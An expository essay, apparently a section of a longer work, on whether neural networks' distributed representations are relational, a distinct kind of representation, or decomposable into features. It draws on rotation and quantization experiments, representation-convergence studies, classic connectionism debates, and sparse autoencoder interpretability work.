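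Transformers also normalize the vector before each layer, but Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues (2024) explain in *QuaRot* why a common form of this step doesn't interfere with a rotation. The step divides the vector by its length, which a rotation doesn't change. It may also rescale each coordinate by a learned factor, but one can move those factors into the neighbouring matrices before rotating.

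The researcher Tim Dettmers found that in large transformers some coordinates of the stream reach values up to 20 times as large as any other, which should not happen if the stream's axes are arbitrary. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) studies the effect in a model with 200 million weights, where between 20 and 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer produced outliers. The paper also measures kurtosis, which is high when extreme values are common. The coordinates of a random direction follow a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 3. The model's vectors had a kurtosis far above 3, which fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

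The model worked about as well without its preferred axes. Its accuracy hardly changed when Elhage and colleagues rotated every matrix of the trained model at random. They also trained new models with random rotations between the stream and the layers, and these learned as well as the ordinary one. By elimination, they suspected that the preferred axes come from Adam, the usual training algorithm, though they did not claim to have proved this. Adam adjusts each weight by an amount that depends on that weight's own recent history, so unlike plain gradient descent, it treats the axes differently from all other directions.

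Later experiments support the suspicion. The LessWrong post *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* reports that a small language model had no preferred axes when it was trained with gradient descent instead of Adam. In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Singh (2026) trained pairs of networks that differed only by a rotation within each attention head, the part of a transformer that determines which other tokens to draw on. The two networks in a pair computed exactly the same function at the start and saw the same data in the same order. With Adam, their outputs differed after a single step by about 10,000 times as much as rounding error would explain. By the end of training, the weights that determine attention were 56 per cent apart, measured in a way that ignores rotation. With gradient descent, the networks did not diverge.

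The experiment used a two-layer network learning to add numbers modulo 47, though Singh also confirmed the split in a network as wide as the smallest GPT-2. So the claim that rotation makes no difference holds for a finished network, but rotating a network before training it with Adam can change the network that training produces.

The outliers depend on the training recipe. *μnit Scaling* (2025) reports them in the layer inputs of standard models with 1 to 13 billion weights, but not in models of the same sizes trained with a different scaling scheme. Large size alone is therefore not a good reason to treat an outlying coordinate as a natural unit of meaning.

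Other structure in the stream doesn't depend on the axes. In an informal account of a 2026 preprint, Guda describes measuring directions relative to the one that stands for the token the model is about to predict. After removing that direction, Guda took the few directions along which the vectors varied most and rotated the vectors within them at every step while the models wrote, without rotating anything else in the network to compensate. The text diverged from the original at the first or second token on average, compared with about the 23rd when Guda did the same to random directions. The preprint is one person's work, but the experiment usefully complements the harmless rotations. A rotation does damage when it changes how the vectors relate to the weights that use them.

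### Can two networks mean the same thing?

In *A Neurocomputational Perspective* (1989) and earlier papers, the philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that a brain state's position in a space whose axes are the activity levels of neurons determines what it represents. A taste, for example, is a point in a space with one axis for each type of taste receptor, and similar tastes are close together.

Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in *Holism* (1992) that if a thought is identified by its position in a space, there is no way to say that two people share it. Two positions can be the same only if the axes are the same. If the axes are particular neurons, two people can't share a thought, because their brains have different neurons. If the axes are what the neurons represent, such as sweetness, then the theory assumes the kind of content it was supposed to explain. Requiring only similar content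 doesn't help, they argued, because two points can be compared only after their axes have been matched.

The rotated network suggests a reply, which Churchland later adopted, that the axes needn't match if the distances between points do. Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell developed a way to measure this in *Content and Cluster Analysis* (2000). They trained small networks to sort colours into categories, giving them different encodings of the colours and different numbers of units in the hidden layer, between input and output. They then showed each network the same colours, listed the distances between every pair of its hidden vectors, and correlated the lists from different networks. The correlations were generally high, even between networks with no axes in common.

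A high correlation between two networks' distances applies only to the items tested. Suppose we compare the two-unit network with a three-unit network that has a local code, in which fur is (1, 0, 0), wheels is (0, 1, 0) and lettering is (0, 0, 1). We show both networks the three features separately and a blank picture. In the first network, the features are 1.73 from each other and 1 from the blank. In the second, they are 1.41 from each other and 1 from the blank. The two lists of six distances correlate perfectly. But the correlation is no longer perfect if we add a picture with all three features, because the first network puts it in the same place as the blank picture and the second puts it 1.73 away.

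Fodor and Lepore's objection still has some force. Laakso and Cottrell knew which points to compare because the same colour had produced them, so the match between the networks relied on something outside both spaces.

### What do large networks share?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) made the much bolder proposal that as networks grow more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when some learn from images and others from text. One of its measures finds each item's nearest neighbours in both networks and calculates the fraction they share. Between vision and language models, this score rose with capability, but only to about 0.16 out of 1, and the researchers left open whether that was a lot.

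Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that some of the evidence for convergence was an artefact. Several popular measures, which compare all the distances or correlations in two spaces at once, give a positive score even to unrelated representations. The score rises with the number of dimensions relative to the number of items, so wider networks look more alike. Deeper networks also look more alike, because researchers often compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the best match. A network with 24 layers and one with 32 give 768 comparisons, and the more comparisons there are, the more likely a high score is to occur by chance.

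They correct for this by shuffling the items in one network, so that the vector for a photograph of a dog might be paired with a caption about a bridge. They repeat the whole comparison many times, including the search for the best layers, to find how high a score chance can produce. Only the part of the real score above that threshold counts. If the threshold is 0.2 and the real score is 0.3, the corrected score is (0.3 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2), or 0.125.

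After this correction, most of the convergence on the global measures disappeared. Inputs still tended to have the same nearest neighbours across networks, but the distances to those neighbours differed. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge only on which inputs are near each other.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the measures in this comparison differ in two ways. The neighbour measure is local and ignores exact distances, while the others are global and depend on them. To separate the two differences, the paper uses a global measure that ignores exact distances. It finds the shortest set of links that joins all the items into a single network in each model, then counts how many of these links each pair of models shares.

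Agreement about the links remained after the correction and generally rose with capability, just as agreement about neighbours did. But when You and colleagues also required the lengths of the shared links to agree, the scores fell and the upward trend flattened. The same happened for neighbours, and they found this pattern in models of video and text too.

The requirement that lengths match becomes strict quickly as the tolerance is reduced. The comparison multiplies each shared link by a weight that falls as the two lengths differ, and the tolerance sets how fast it falls. If one model makes a link 10 per cent longer than the other, the link keeps about 91 per cent of its value at the most tolerant setting. At the middle setting it keeps less than a hundredth of 1 per cent, and even a 1 per cent difference removes more than half the link's value. So the results are good evidence that models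 don't share exact distances, but two models could fail the stricter tests and still roughly agree.

Both measures that held up depend only on the order of the distances, so any change that preserves this order leaves the neighbours and the shortest links as they were. The structure that large networks share most reliably is therefore closer to the Mohs scale, which only ranks minerals by hardness, than to a scale of length.

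### Matching two spaces without a dictionary

Like Laakso and Cottrell's, all these comparisons start with a list of which vectors correspond. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a translator between two models' text vectors without a list of which ones came from the same text. Training rewarded the translator when its outputs were hard to distinguish from the target model's real vectors, when translating a vector there and back returned the original, and when translation preserved the distances between vectors.

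For the best pairs of models, the translations had a cosine similarity of up to 0.92 with the vectors that the target model gave to the same texts. That is an angle of about 23 degrees, which is very small in a space with hundreds of dimensions. In some tests, the translator matched more than 8,000 shuffled vectors without an error.

This is the best answer so far to Fodor and Lepore, because the relations within each space were enough to work out which points corresponded. This matching only works if the space is asymmetrical. The triangle of fur, wheels and lettering looks the same when turned 120 degrees, so a translator could not tell which corner was fur. Language seems to be irregular enough to avoid this problem.

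Even a perfect translation doesn't establish what either space represents. Jha and colleagues could extract information about the original texts from translated vectors because they already had tools for interpreting the target model's vectors. Someone with two spaces of unknown origin could match them point by point and still not know whether the vectors represented medical records or recipes.

### Do the exact magnitudes matter?

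Engineers have tested how much precision networks need, because storing each number in fewer bits saves memory and makes a model cheaper to run. With four bits, a number can have only 16 values. If these are evenly spaced between −1 and 1, they are about 0.13 apart, so 0.50 and 0.52 round to the same value.

Outlying coordinates make this harder. If one coordinate reaches 20, the 16 values have to cover the range from −20 to 20, so they are about 2.7 apart. Then 0.2 and 1.0 both become 1.3, and most of the information in the ordinary coordinates is lost. Ashkboos and colleagues solved the problem with a rotation. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a suitable rotation spreads an outlier of 20 across all the coordinates, contributing only about 0.3 to each. Because the rotation leaves the model's output unchanged, it barely reduces accuracy.

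They applied this to the version of Llama 2 with 70 billion weights, storing its weights, activations and memory of earlier tokens with four bits per number. The model kept 99 per cent of its performance on tasks for which it was given no examples. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by at most 0.47. They found no loss in Llama 2 models when they used six or eight bits.

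Other researchers prevent the outliers during training. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) describes a model with 1.4 billion weights that Park and colleagues trained in this way on a trillion tokens. Rounding to four bits harmed it much less than it harmed a comparison model trained with Adam, although the two models also had different architectures. In *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026), models trained with Muon, an alternative to Adam, lost less from rounding on six of eight benchmarks. Weights can take even fewer values. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) reported in *The Era of 1-bit LLMs* that a model with 3 billion weights, each of them −1, 0 or 1, matched an ordinary model of the same size, though its activations still used eight bits.

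These results rule out the idea that the meaning of an activation vector depends on its last decimal places, but they don't show that magnitude is unimportant. Sixteen values are enough to distinguish a weak signal from a strong one, and a layer adds up thousands of products, so many of the small rounding errors cancel.

On the philosopher Corey Maley's account, a representation can be coarse and still be quantitative. He argues in *Analog and Digital, Continuous and Discrete* (2011) that a representation is analog if some quantity in it grows or shrinks with the quantity it represents, whether or not it varies smoothly. The second hand of a clock is analog even if it ticks, because a larger angle stands for more seconds. The numeral 9 is digital because it isn't a bigger mark than 8.

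By this definition, a network has an analog representation of size if its vectors extend further along some direction for larger animals. The definition applies even if a digital computer stores each coordinate in bits, or if rounding leaves only 16 steps. Such a representation is about as quantitative as one can be, because the network uses more of one thing to represent more of another. Many features may not work like this. For example, a vector's extent along a direction may reflect how likely a picture is to contain fur rather than how much fur there is.

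### Language as a system of differences

Some scholars of literature and culture think these findings vindicate an old theory of language. Ferdinand de Saussure, the founder of structural linguistics, held that a word has no meaning by itself and gets its value from its differences from other words. In *Language Machines* (2025), Leif Weatherby argues that large language models show this theory at work. He told Robin Manley in an interview that the whole system of signs comes first and that reference to things is one of its products. As Farrell (2025) explains in *Cultural theory was right about the death of the author*, Weatherby's point is that a model whose tokens relate only to other tokens still produces real language, so theories that start from reference have the order backwards. Farrell stresses that Weatherby isn't denying that the world exists.

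The philosopher Peter Wolfendale agrees with part of this. In his review of the book, *Computation and its Connotations*, he recalls thinking that Word2Vec, an early program for making word vectors, was the clearest vindication of Saussure yet. Only the relative values of its vectors matter, and he adds that two networks with different random starting weights tend to arrive at the same relative values. The work on convergence suggests a more cautious claim for large models, because their representations match more closely in which items are neighbours than in how far apart items are.

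But Wolfendale doubts that meaning consists of these relations. As an inferentialist, he thinks a sentence gets its meaning from what it implies and what implies it. A parrot that has learned to squawk "That's red!" at red things doesn't understand "red", because it doesn't know that red things are coloured or that they aren't green. This theory is also relational, but its relations hold between whole sentences and often run in one direction. If something is a tiger, it is an animal, but an animal needn't be a tiger. Distance alone can't represent such a one-way relation, or the lopsided comparison of North Korea and China, because distance is the same in both directions. Later layers might still compute the relation from the vectors.

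As a compromise, Wolfendale distinguishes implication from connotation. "That's strange" and "that's queer" can support the same conclusions but bring different things to mind. He argues that language models learn both kinds of relation without separating them, and he speculates that training models to reason step by step on checkable problems helps to separate them. If he is right, two words may be close in the space because one implies the other or merely because they belong to the same style of talk.

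Arseniev-Koehler (2021), in *Theoretical foundations and limits of word embeddings*, raises a more basic doubt about whether word vectors implement structural linguistics. The vectors rely on the principle that words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts. This can be read weakly, as saying that a word's use correlates with its meaning, whatever meaning is, or strongly, as saying that a word's meaning consists in its use. Only the strong reading is structuralist, but the vectors work equally well on either.

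Saussure's followers also treated language as a single coherent system, which suits older word vectors better than current models. Arseniev-Koehler cites a study in which one fixed vector could explain less than 5 per cent of the variation among the vectors that a context-sensitive model gave to the same word. A word's neighbours also depend on more than other words. In one experiment she describes, the words closest to "apple" were "apples", "pear", "fruit" and "berry" when a program learned from text alone, and "bite", "snack", "chips" and "chew" when it also learned from sounds.

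Weatherby's argument is weakest here. A model trained only on text can learn only how words relate to each other, so finding such relations in it is unsurprising. The people who wrote the text were often describing things. "Apple" and "pear" occur in similar sentences partly because people eat both, so some of the structure the model learns comes from the world, even if the model has no other access to it.

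### How far is content relational?

Rotation shows that a vector's coordinates have no meaning of their own, and the work on convergence shows that different networks can share relations without sharing axes. Eliminative structuralists would go further. *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (Culcu, 2025) defines their view as holding that only structures exist and that the things in them are mere nodes. Applied to a network, this would mean that a vector's content is only its place among the other vectors.

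The symmetrical triangle is a counterexample. The vectors for fur, wheels and lettering all have the same relations to one another, yet their contents differ. They differ because pictures of fur produce one vector and pictures of wheels produce another, and because the rest of the network responds differently to each. These are also relations, but they connect the vectors to the network's inputs and outputs. Content can therefore be entirely relational without being determined by the geometry of the vectors alone.

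Whether this structure counts as qualitative depends on how much the word is meant to imply. It is qualitative in the mathematicians' sense, because the relations persist when the coordinates rotate, the number of units changes or engineers round the values. But the relations that networks share best are comparisons of nearer and further, which are comparisons of more and less. These relations also occur in representations that aren't distributed. The three-unit network had one unit for each feature and still matched the two-unit network perfectly on the four test pictures, so anyone who calls the two-unit network's representation qualitative on these grounds has to say the same of the three-unit network's.

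## Are distributed representations a kind of their own, different from sentences and pictures?

If a local code can share these relations of near and far, something else must set distributed representations apart. Several philosophers looked for that difference in the late 1980s, when networks had just become popular again. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dispute between connectionists and classicists, who modelled the mind on the digital computer, over which approach could account for language and reasoning. If networks represent things in their own way, the classicists had missed something, but otherwise networks were at most a new way to implement existing ideas.

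### Sentences, pictures and a possible third kind

In *Representational Genera* (1991), John Haugeland asks whether distributed representation is a third kind of representation, alongside two familiar ones, the logical and the iconic. Logical representations include languages, logical notations and computer programs, and iconic representations include pictures, maps and scale models.

As Roth explains in *Haugeland on Representational Genera*, Haugeland thought that sentences and pictures represent different things. On the usual account, they can represent the same thing, such as a dog, and differ only in how they relate to it. For Haugeland, the sentence "the Earth is round" picks out an object and one of its properties. The content of a silhouette of the Earth against a bright background is only a pattern of light and dark from one viewpoint, so it picks out neither the object nor the property.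 If the Earth were transparent, the sentence could still be true but the silhouette would be wrong.

Haugeland used this to explain why nobody can translate between the two kinds mechanically. A photograph of a page of text records the text, and a reader can recover it, but the photograph represents a pattern of light, not what the text describes. Similarly, a detective who writes a report from a photograph of a crime scene has to use knowledge of the world to add what the objects are.

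A commenter on Roth's post suggested that the difference is one of degree. A full-size model copies nearly everything about its object, a photograph loses the third dimension, the London Underground map keeps little more than the connections between stations, and a sentence keeps almost nothing. If so, even pictures and sentences would differ only in how much of the object they preserve.

By Haugeland's standard, distributed representations would need contents with a structure that neither sentences nor pictures have to count as a third kind. Spreading contents that sentences or pictures already have over more units would not be enough. The two-unit and three-unit networks both represent fur, wheels and lettering, so by this standard they use the same kind of representation, although only the two-unit code is distributed.

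Tim van Gelder distinguished distributed representations by how they use their resources rather than by what they represent. In his dissertation, *Distributed Representation* (1989), a scheme is distributed if it represents many contents over the same resources, so that a single point in its space stands for many contents at once. He called this superposition. His sense of the term is wider than the one used for features, because it doesn't require more features than dimensions. By his definition, the two-unit code is distributed but the three-unit code isn't.

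Van Gelder concluded that distributed schemes are incompatible with both symbols and images, as cognitive scientists usually define them. Each word in a written sentence has its own place, and each region of a photograph shows its own part of the scene, but in a fully shared code no region belongs to any one content. In *Why distributed representation is inherently non-symbolic* (1990), he again defended the claim about symbols, against people who thought distribution was only a way of implementing them. He is less confident in a later article, *Distributed vs. local representation*, where he allows that the essence of distribution may have nothing to do with how contents share resources, and mentions that Haugeland had proposed an alternative.

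### Coffee with and without the cup

*On the proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988) distinguishes distributed representations from symbolic ones by how fine-grained their parts are. Classical models use symbols that mean roughly what English words mean. In the networks Smolensky describes, each unit stands for something finer than the concepts people consciously use, so it takes many units to represent what one symbol does. He calls this the subconceptual level and places it between symbols and neurons.

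Smolensky's main example came from an opponent, Zenon Pylyshyn, who suggested in a 1984 debate that a network's representation of coffee is its representation of a cup with coffee minus its representation of a cup without coffee. Smolensky tried this subtraction with an invented list of features. It is much like the later subtractions with "king" and "queen".

| Feature | Cup with coffee | Cup without coffee | Difference |
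|---|---|---|---|
| Upright container with a handle | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Hot liquid | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Burnt odour | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Brown liquid with a flat top | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Brown liquid with curved sides and bottom | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Brown liquid touching porcelain | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The subtraction leaves coffee as it is in a cup, with curved sides and in contact with porcelain, both of which depend on the cup. The same subtraction with a can of coffee might leave dry brown grains, and with a coffee tree it might leave red berries. Smolensky concluded that a network represents coffee with a family of overlapping vectors rather than a single one, and that what the vectors have in common explains why the network treats them alike. A classical model uses the same symbol for coffee everywhere, and the context consists of the symbols around it, whereas in Smolensky's networks the context changes the internal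 structure of the symbol.

This is a good argument against expecting a network to divide neatly into word-sized parts. But every row of the table has a stable meaning, and the rows together account for the whole vector, so Smolensky's own example is decomposable. He said that real features should be finer than these, but finer features would be no less stable. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn also found it extraordinary that he thought such features were unique to networks, since classical theorists had long used them to analyse speech sounds, vision and the meanings of words.

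Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus went further in *Making a Mind versus Modeling the Brain* (1988). They accepted that some of a network's internal units respond to features that people can name, but they thought most units have no such interpretation, because a unit's activity also depends on which other features are present. In the two-unit network, for example, the second unit gives 0.87 for wheels but 0 for wheels with lettering. Training also doesn't require internal units to match anyone's vocabulary because, as Smolensky pointed out, it specifies values for the output units but not for the internal ones.

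The Dreyfuses' point is sound for single units, but combinations of units may have more stable meanings, and lacking a name doesn't make something indivisible.

### Structure or implementation?

Fodor and Pylyshyn noted with amusement that connectionism's "fan club" included both the Dreyfuses, who thought that computational psychology ignored meaning, and Paul Churchland, who thought that psychologists relied on meaning too much. Fodor and Pylyshyn themselves objected that networks lacked structure.

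Fodor and Pylyshyn used "systematicity" for the fact that anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, and anyone who can infer P from "P and Q" can also infer it from "P and Q and R". Classical models explain this easily because their symbol for "A and B" literally contains the symbol for "A", so a process that recognizes "A" in one expression can recognize it in others.

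A network that only switches on its units for John, loving and the girl can't represent who loves whom. It could instead have one unit for John as the lover and another for John as the loved one. But those two units would be no more closely related than any other two, so the ability to think that John loves the girl would give no reason to expect the ability to think that she loves him. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that connectionist networks either lacked constituent structure and could not explain systematicity, or had it and merely implemented a classical system, as transistors implement a computer program. Whether the codes were local or distributed made little difference to this argument.

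Smolensky's answer was the tensor product. To represent a phrase, a network multiplies each entry of a word's vector by each entry of a vector for the word's role, such as "first word" or "second word", and adds up the results for all the words. Jerry Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1990) that the parts of a classical expression occur whenever the expression does, but the parts of a tensor product generally don't occur when it does, and parts that don't occur can't cause anything. They also objected that Smolensky had shown only that a network could be systematic, when the task was to explain why minds always are.

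### Two words in four units

In *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes* (1989), van Gelder had already accepted that a distributed representation might not contain its parts, but denied that this was a decisive objection. He distinguished two ways of building a whole from parts. A concatenative scheme keeps the parts in the whole, as "dog house" contains "dog". A functionally compositional scheme needs only general, reliable processes for building the whole from its parts and recovering them.

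His example used the logician Kurt Gödel's method of turning formulas into numbers. If the sign for "not" has the number 3 and P has the number 5, "not P" becomes 2³ × 3⁵, which is 1944. Neither 3 nor 5 appears among the digits of 1944, but factorizing it recovers both as the exponents.

A small tensor product does the same with two words. The vector (2, 1) stands for "dog" and (1, 3) for "house", while (1, 1) stands for the role of first word and (1, −1) for the role of second word.

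| Phrase | Concatenative code | Tensor product code |
|---|---|---|
| dog house | (2, 1, 1, 3) | (3, 1, 4, −2) |
| house dog | (1, 3, 2, 1) | (3, −1, 4, 2) |

In the tensor product code, the first two numbers for "dog house" are the sum and difference of the words' first entries, 2 + 1 and 2 − 1. The last two are the sum and difference of their second entries, 1 + 3 and 1 − 3. Neither word's vector appears in the result. Halving the sum of each pair gives (3 + 1) / 2 = 2 and (4 − 2) / 2 = 1, which is "dog". Halving the difference gives 1 and 3, which is "house". All four units help to represent both words, so the code is distributed by van Gelder's definition, yet both words can be recovered from it exactly.

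Van Gelder argued that "representations of structure need not be structured representations." He described a network by Jordan Pollack that learned to store sequences of varying length as patterns over one set of hidden units. The network could reliably recover the items in the right order, but analysis of the patterns found nothing that could count as copies of the items.

This gives connectionists a third option besides Fodor and Pylyshyn's two. Van Gelder argued that such codes do have structure, because phrases built in similar ways end up close together in the space, and later processes could respond to those similarities. They are also more than an implementation of classical symbols, since the classical explanation relied on the symbols being physically present. He admitted that connectionists had scarcely begun to build these processes. David Chalmers gave a small example in *Syntactic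 Transformations on Distributed Representations* (1990), where a network turned codes for active sentences directly into codes for passive ones without unpacking them first. Lormand, in *Connectionist Languages of Thought*, agrees that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument fails, but thinks their conclusion holds despite the counterexamples of Smolensky, van Gelder and Chalmers.

The two-word example also weakens Fodor and McLaughlin's first objection. Apart from a uniform stretch, its two codes differ only in the choice of axes. The angle between "dog house" and "house dog" is the same in both, about 48 degrees, and a later layer can recover each entry of "dog" from either code with a single weighted sum. In the main data path of a transformer, the choice of axes need not affect the output at all. It would be strange if that choice decided whether "dog" was there to cause anything. (Gödel's numbers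 are further from concatenation, because no fixed set of weights on the digits would recover the parts of every formula. That takes factorizing.)

Their second objection is harder to dismiss, because a network could learn to build "dog house" without learning to build "house dog". But a programmer could write a classical program with the same gap, so the objection applies to classical systems too.

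### What happens when the system learns something new

Marin Marinov doubted that neural networks differ in any important way from symbolic systems. In *On the Spuriousness of the Symbolic/Subsymbolic Distinction* (1993), he compared networks with programs such as ID3, which learns from examples by building a decision tree. Each branching point uses whichever question, such as whether an animal has feathers, best separates the examples. ID3's trees are plainly symbolic, but Marinov argued that the two kinds of system differed in performance only slightly and not systematically.

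In his reply, *Superpositional connectionism* (1993), Andy Clark conceded that fine-grained features, distribution and statistical learning don't make networks special, even together. He thought networks were special because they store many things in the same place. Two systems may give the same answers after training but still differ while they are learning, or when they go on to learn something else.

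A single unit with two weights and no cut-off is enough to show this. Suppose it should output 1 for the input (1, 0) and 0 for the input (0.6, 0.8). With weights (1, 0), it correctly outputs 1 for the first input but outputs 0.6 for the second. A standard learning rule corrects the error by changing the weights in proportion to the second input. One full step changes them to (0.64, −0.48). The second output is now 0, but the first has fallen to 0.64. The weights (1, −0.75) would give both correct outputs, and the unit would approach them if training kept alternating between the two inputs. ID3's trees have less of this problem because a programmer can add a branch for new cases without changing the others.

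This is a better candidate for a distinctive property than the size of the features, and it also lets a fact about chimpanzees spread to gorillas. But the amount varies. The two inputs in the example have a dot product of 0.6. If the dot product were 0.03, the typical size for random directions in 1,000 dimensions, the first output would have fallen only to about 0.999.

### Do deep networks have meaningful parts?

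The networks in that debate were tiny by current standards. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, raises a related question about modern networks, especially those that scientists use. When AI researchers say that a layer represents something, they usually mean that its activity has a function inside the network. Philosophers of science mean that a model corresponds to something outside it, called its target. Duede's question is about the second meaning.

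Models correspond to their targets in more or less detail. In a simple statistical model that predicts weight from height, nearly every term stands for something about people. A lattice gas, by contrast, simulates a flowing liquid as points that move around a grid in steps. It reproduces the overall flow, but real liquids have no such grid. Duede calls the first kind fine-grained and the second highly idealized.

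He argues that deep networks do have targets, because their inputs and outputs stand for things such as a person's height. But he sees no good reason to think that the units, groups of units and weights in between stand for particular aspects of the target, so he concludes that scientists should treat the network as a highly idealized model.

One of Duede's examples is a network that predicts the energy involved in forming a material from its elements. Its developers saw that the early layers grouped elements by their place in the periodic table, and concluded that the network had learned essential knowledge of chemistry. Duede replies that they had assumed what they needed to show. He makes a similar point about heat maps that mark which parts of a picture affected a network's answer. Networks often rely on accidental clues, such as the blurred backgrounds common in wildlife photographs,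 so a map that highlights an eagle's beak is less reassuring than it looks.

He also considers a very strong reading of "distributed", on which every unit helps represent every content and only the whole network represents anything. This would explain why people find it hard to locate meanings inside a network. But it would also make the meaning of any one unit look arbitrary, because retraining the network changes what every unit contributes.

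Much of this argument concerns the burden of proof. Duede acknowledges that a network being hard to interpret doesn't show that it lacks meaningful parts. His point about retraining is strongest for individual units. Relations between inputs are less arbitrary, since separately trained networks tend to place the same inputs close together.

Duede's test makes it fairly clear that refuting him would require interpreting a large proportion of the units and weights in a network's hidden layers in terms of what the network is about. Interpreting groups of units would presumably count too, since his claim includes them. Intervening on a feature would not be enough on its own, because it shows that the feature has a function in the network, but not that it corresponds to anything in the world. Researchers would need to show that correspondence with a check that didn't assume the interpretation,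 such as a correct prediction about untested materials. To answer the point about retraining, the same features would also have to reappear in newly trained networks, though not necessarily on the same units. Because his claim is about deep networks in general, success with one would show only that there are exceptions. Sparse autoencoders now produce thousands of candidate features, so interpreting a large proportion of a network's hidden layers is no longer infeasible.

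### Does a separate kind have to be qualitative?

Even if distributed representations are a kind of their own, that wouldn't make them qualitative. Smolensky's account is the clearest example, because it makes networks more quantitative than classical models. In the classical models he described, an item is either in a category or not, and a rule either applies or doesn't, whereas everything in his networks varies continuously. He expected physics to supply many of the concepts for understanding these networks.

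Smolensky did make one claim that resembles Bergson's view of indivisible wholes. A strict rule has consequences on its own, whereas a weight only makes one unit somewhat more likely to be active when another is, and other weights can override it. Smolensky inferred that only the entire set of weights has any implications. But ordinary sums can behave this way too. No single item on a restaurant bill may determine whether the total is above £50, yet each item adds a fixed amount. Van Gelder's position is even further from Bergson's, because a functionally compositional representation must by definition be reliably separable into its parts.

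Haugeland's view offers more support for the idea that a representation can be hard to put fully into words. If the contents of networks have a different structure from the contents of sentences, describing them in English would require interpretation and probably leave something out. The same is true of photographs, even digital ones, which are grids of brightness values.

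## Can a distributed representation be taken apart into separate features?

A digital photograph is easy to separate into its brightness values, but separating an activation vector into parts first requires a hypothesis about what those parts are. Most researchers have worked from the hypothesis that they are directions in activation space.

### The linear representation hypothesis

According to the linear representation hypothesis, a network represents a feature as a direction, and the strength of the feature as a length along that direction. With *m* features, an activation vector **x** is the sum

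**x** = *a*₁**d**₁ + *a*₂**d**₂ + … + *a*ₘ**d**ₘ

where each **d** is a direction of length one and each *a* is the strength of that feature. In the two-unit network, a picture with fur and wheels is 1 × (1, 0) + 1 × (−0.5, 0.87), with nothing added for lettering.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) separates two claims within the hypothesis. Linear representation means that activation vectors are sums of this form. Linear accessibility means that a weighted sum of the units recovers each feature's strength. The two-unit network has the first property but not quite the second, because a picture of fur alone gives a reading of −0.5 for wheels until the cut-off removes it.

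The difference affects how many features a network can store. If at most *k* of the *m* features are present at once and the decoder may be non-linear, classical results imply that a number of units proportional to *k* × log(*m*/*k*) is enough. For a million features with at most 50 present at once, that expression is about 500. In the same paper, Garg and colleagues trace the evidence for linear structure to word vectors and to 2016 work by Alain and Bengio, who found that features such as the presence of a cat or a dog became easier to extract in the deeper layers of vision models.

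Lewis Smith's *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024) distinguishes two versions of the hypothesis that networks represent features as directions. The weak version covers "some or many" of the features that networks use, while the strong version covers "all (or the vast majority of)" them. Smith, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, considered the weak version well supported and the strong one much more speculative. Activation vectors would be decomposable in general only if the strong version were true and each direction had a stable meaning.

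### How a sparse autoencoder works

The set of directions that a sparse autoencoder learns is often called its dictionary. In its standard form, the method has three formulas:

Encoder: **f** = ReLU(*E*(**x** − **b**) + **c**)

Decoder: **x̂** = *D***f** + **b**

Loss: ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₘ)

The encoder turns the activation vector **x** into a list **f** of *m* strengths, one for each direction in the dictionary. It first subtracts **b**, a learned vector that represents a typical activation, so that the directions only have to describe departures from it. Multiplying the result by the matrix *E* gives its dot product with each row of *E*. The vector **c** then shifts each dot product up or down, and ReLU sets any negative values to zero. By lowering the dot products, **c** can let ReLU remove weak positive interference too.

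The decoder rebuilds the vector by multiplying each learned direction, a column of *D*, by its strength, then summing the results and adding **b** back.

Training tries to minimize the loss, which is the sum of two terms. The first is the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second is the sum of the strengths multiplied by λ, a number the researcher chooses. A larger λ produces fewer active directions but a less accurate rebuilt vector. The columns of *D* must have length one, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by lengthening the columns and shrinking the strengths. A newer variant called TopK has no such penalty and keeps only the largest few readings.

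Suppose the dictionary for the two-unit network contains the arrows for fur, wheels and lettering, the encoder uses the same arrows, **b** and **c** are zero and λ is 0.1. A picture of fur gives strengths of 1, 0 and 0. The decoder rebuilds the vector exactly, and the loss is 0.1. A picture with fur and wheels gives strengths of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the decoder rebuilds only half the vector, and the loss is 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.35. Strengths of 1, 1 and 0 would have rebuilt it exactly, for a loss of 0.2. In this case the dictionary contains the right arrows, but the encoder gives fur and wheels half their correct strengths.

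Training optimizes for sums with few terms. The loss doesn't measure whether the directions in those sums mean anything, so researchers have to check that separately.

### What the first dictionaries showed

The tiny networks that Elhage and colleagues trained in 2022 gave researchers a reason to look for overlapping directions in real ones. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained sparse autoencoders on a one-layer language model. The directions they found included ones for Arabic script, DNA sequences and other kinds of text, and people found these much easier to interpret than the model's individual units. When the researchers strengthened the Arabic direction, the model wrote Arabic.

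Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. Their largest dictionary had 34 million directions. One was active for text about the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and for pictures of it. When they held its activation at ten times the normal maximum, the model produced text identifying itself as the bridge.

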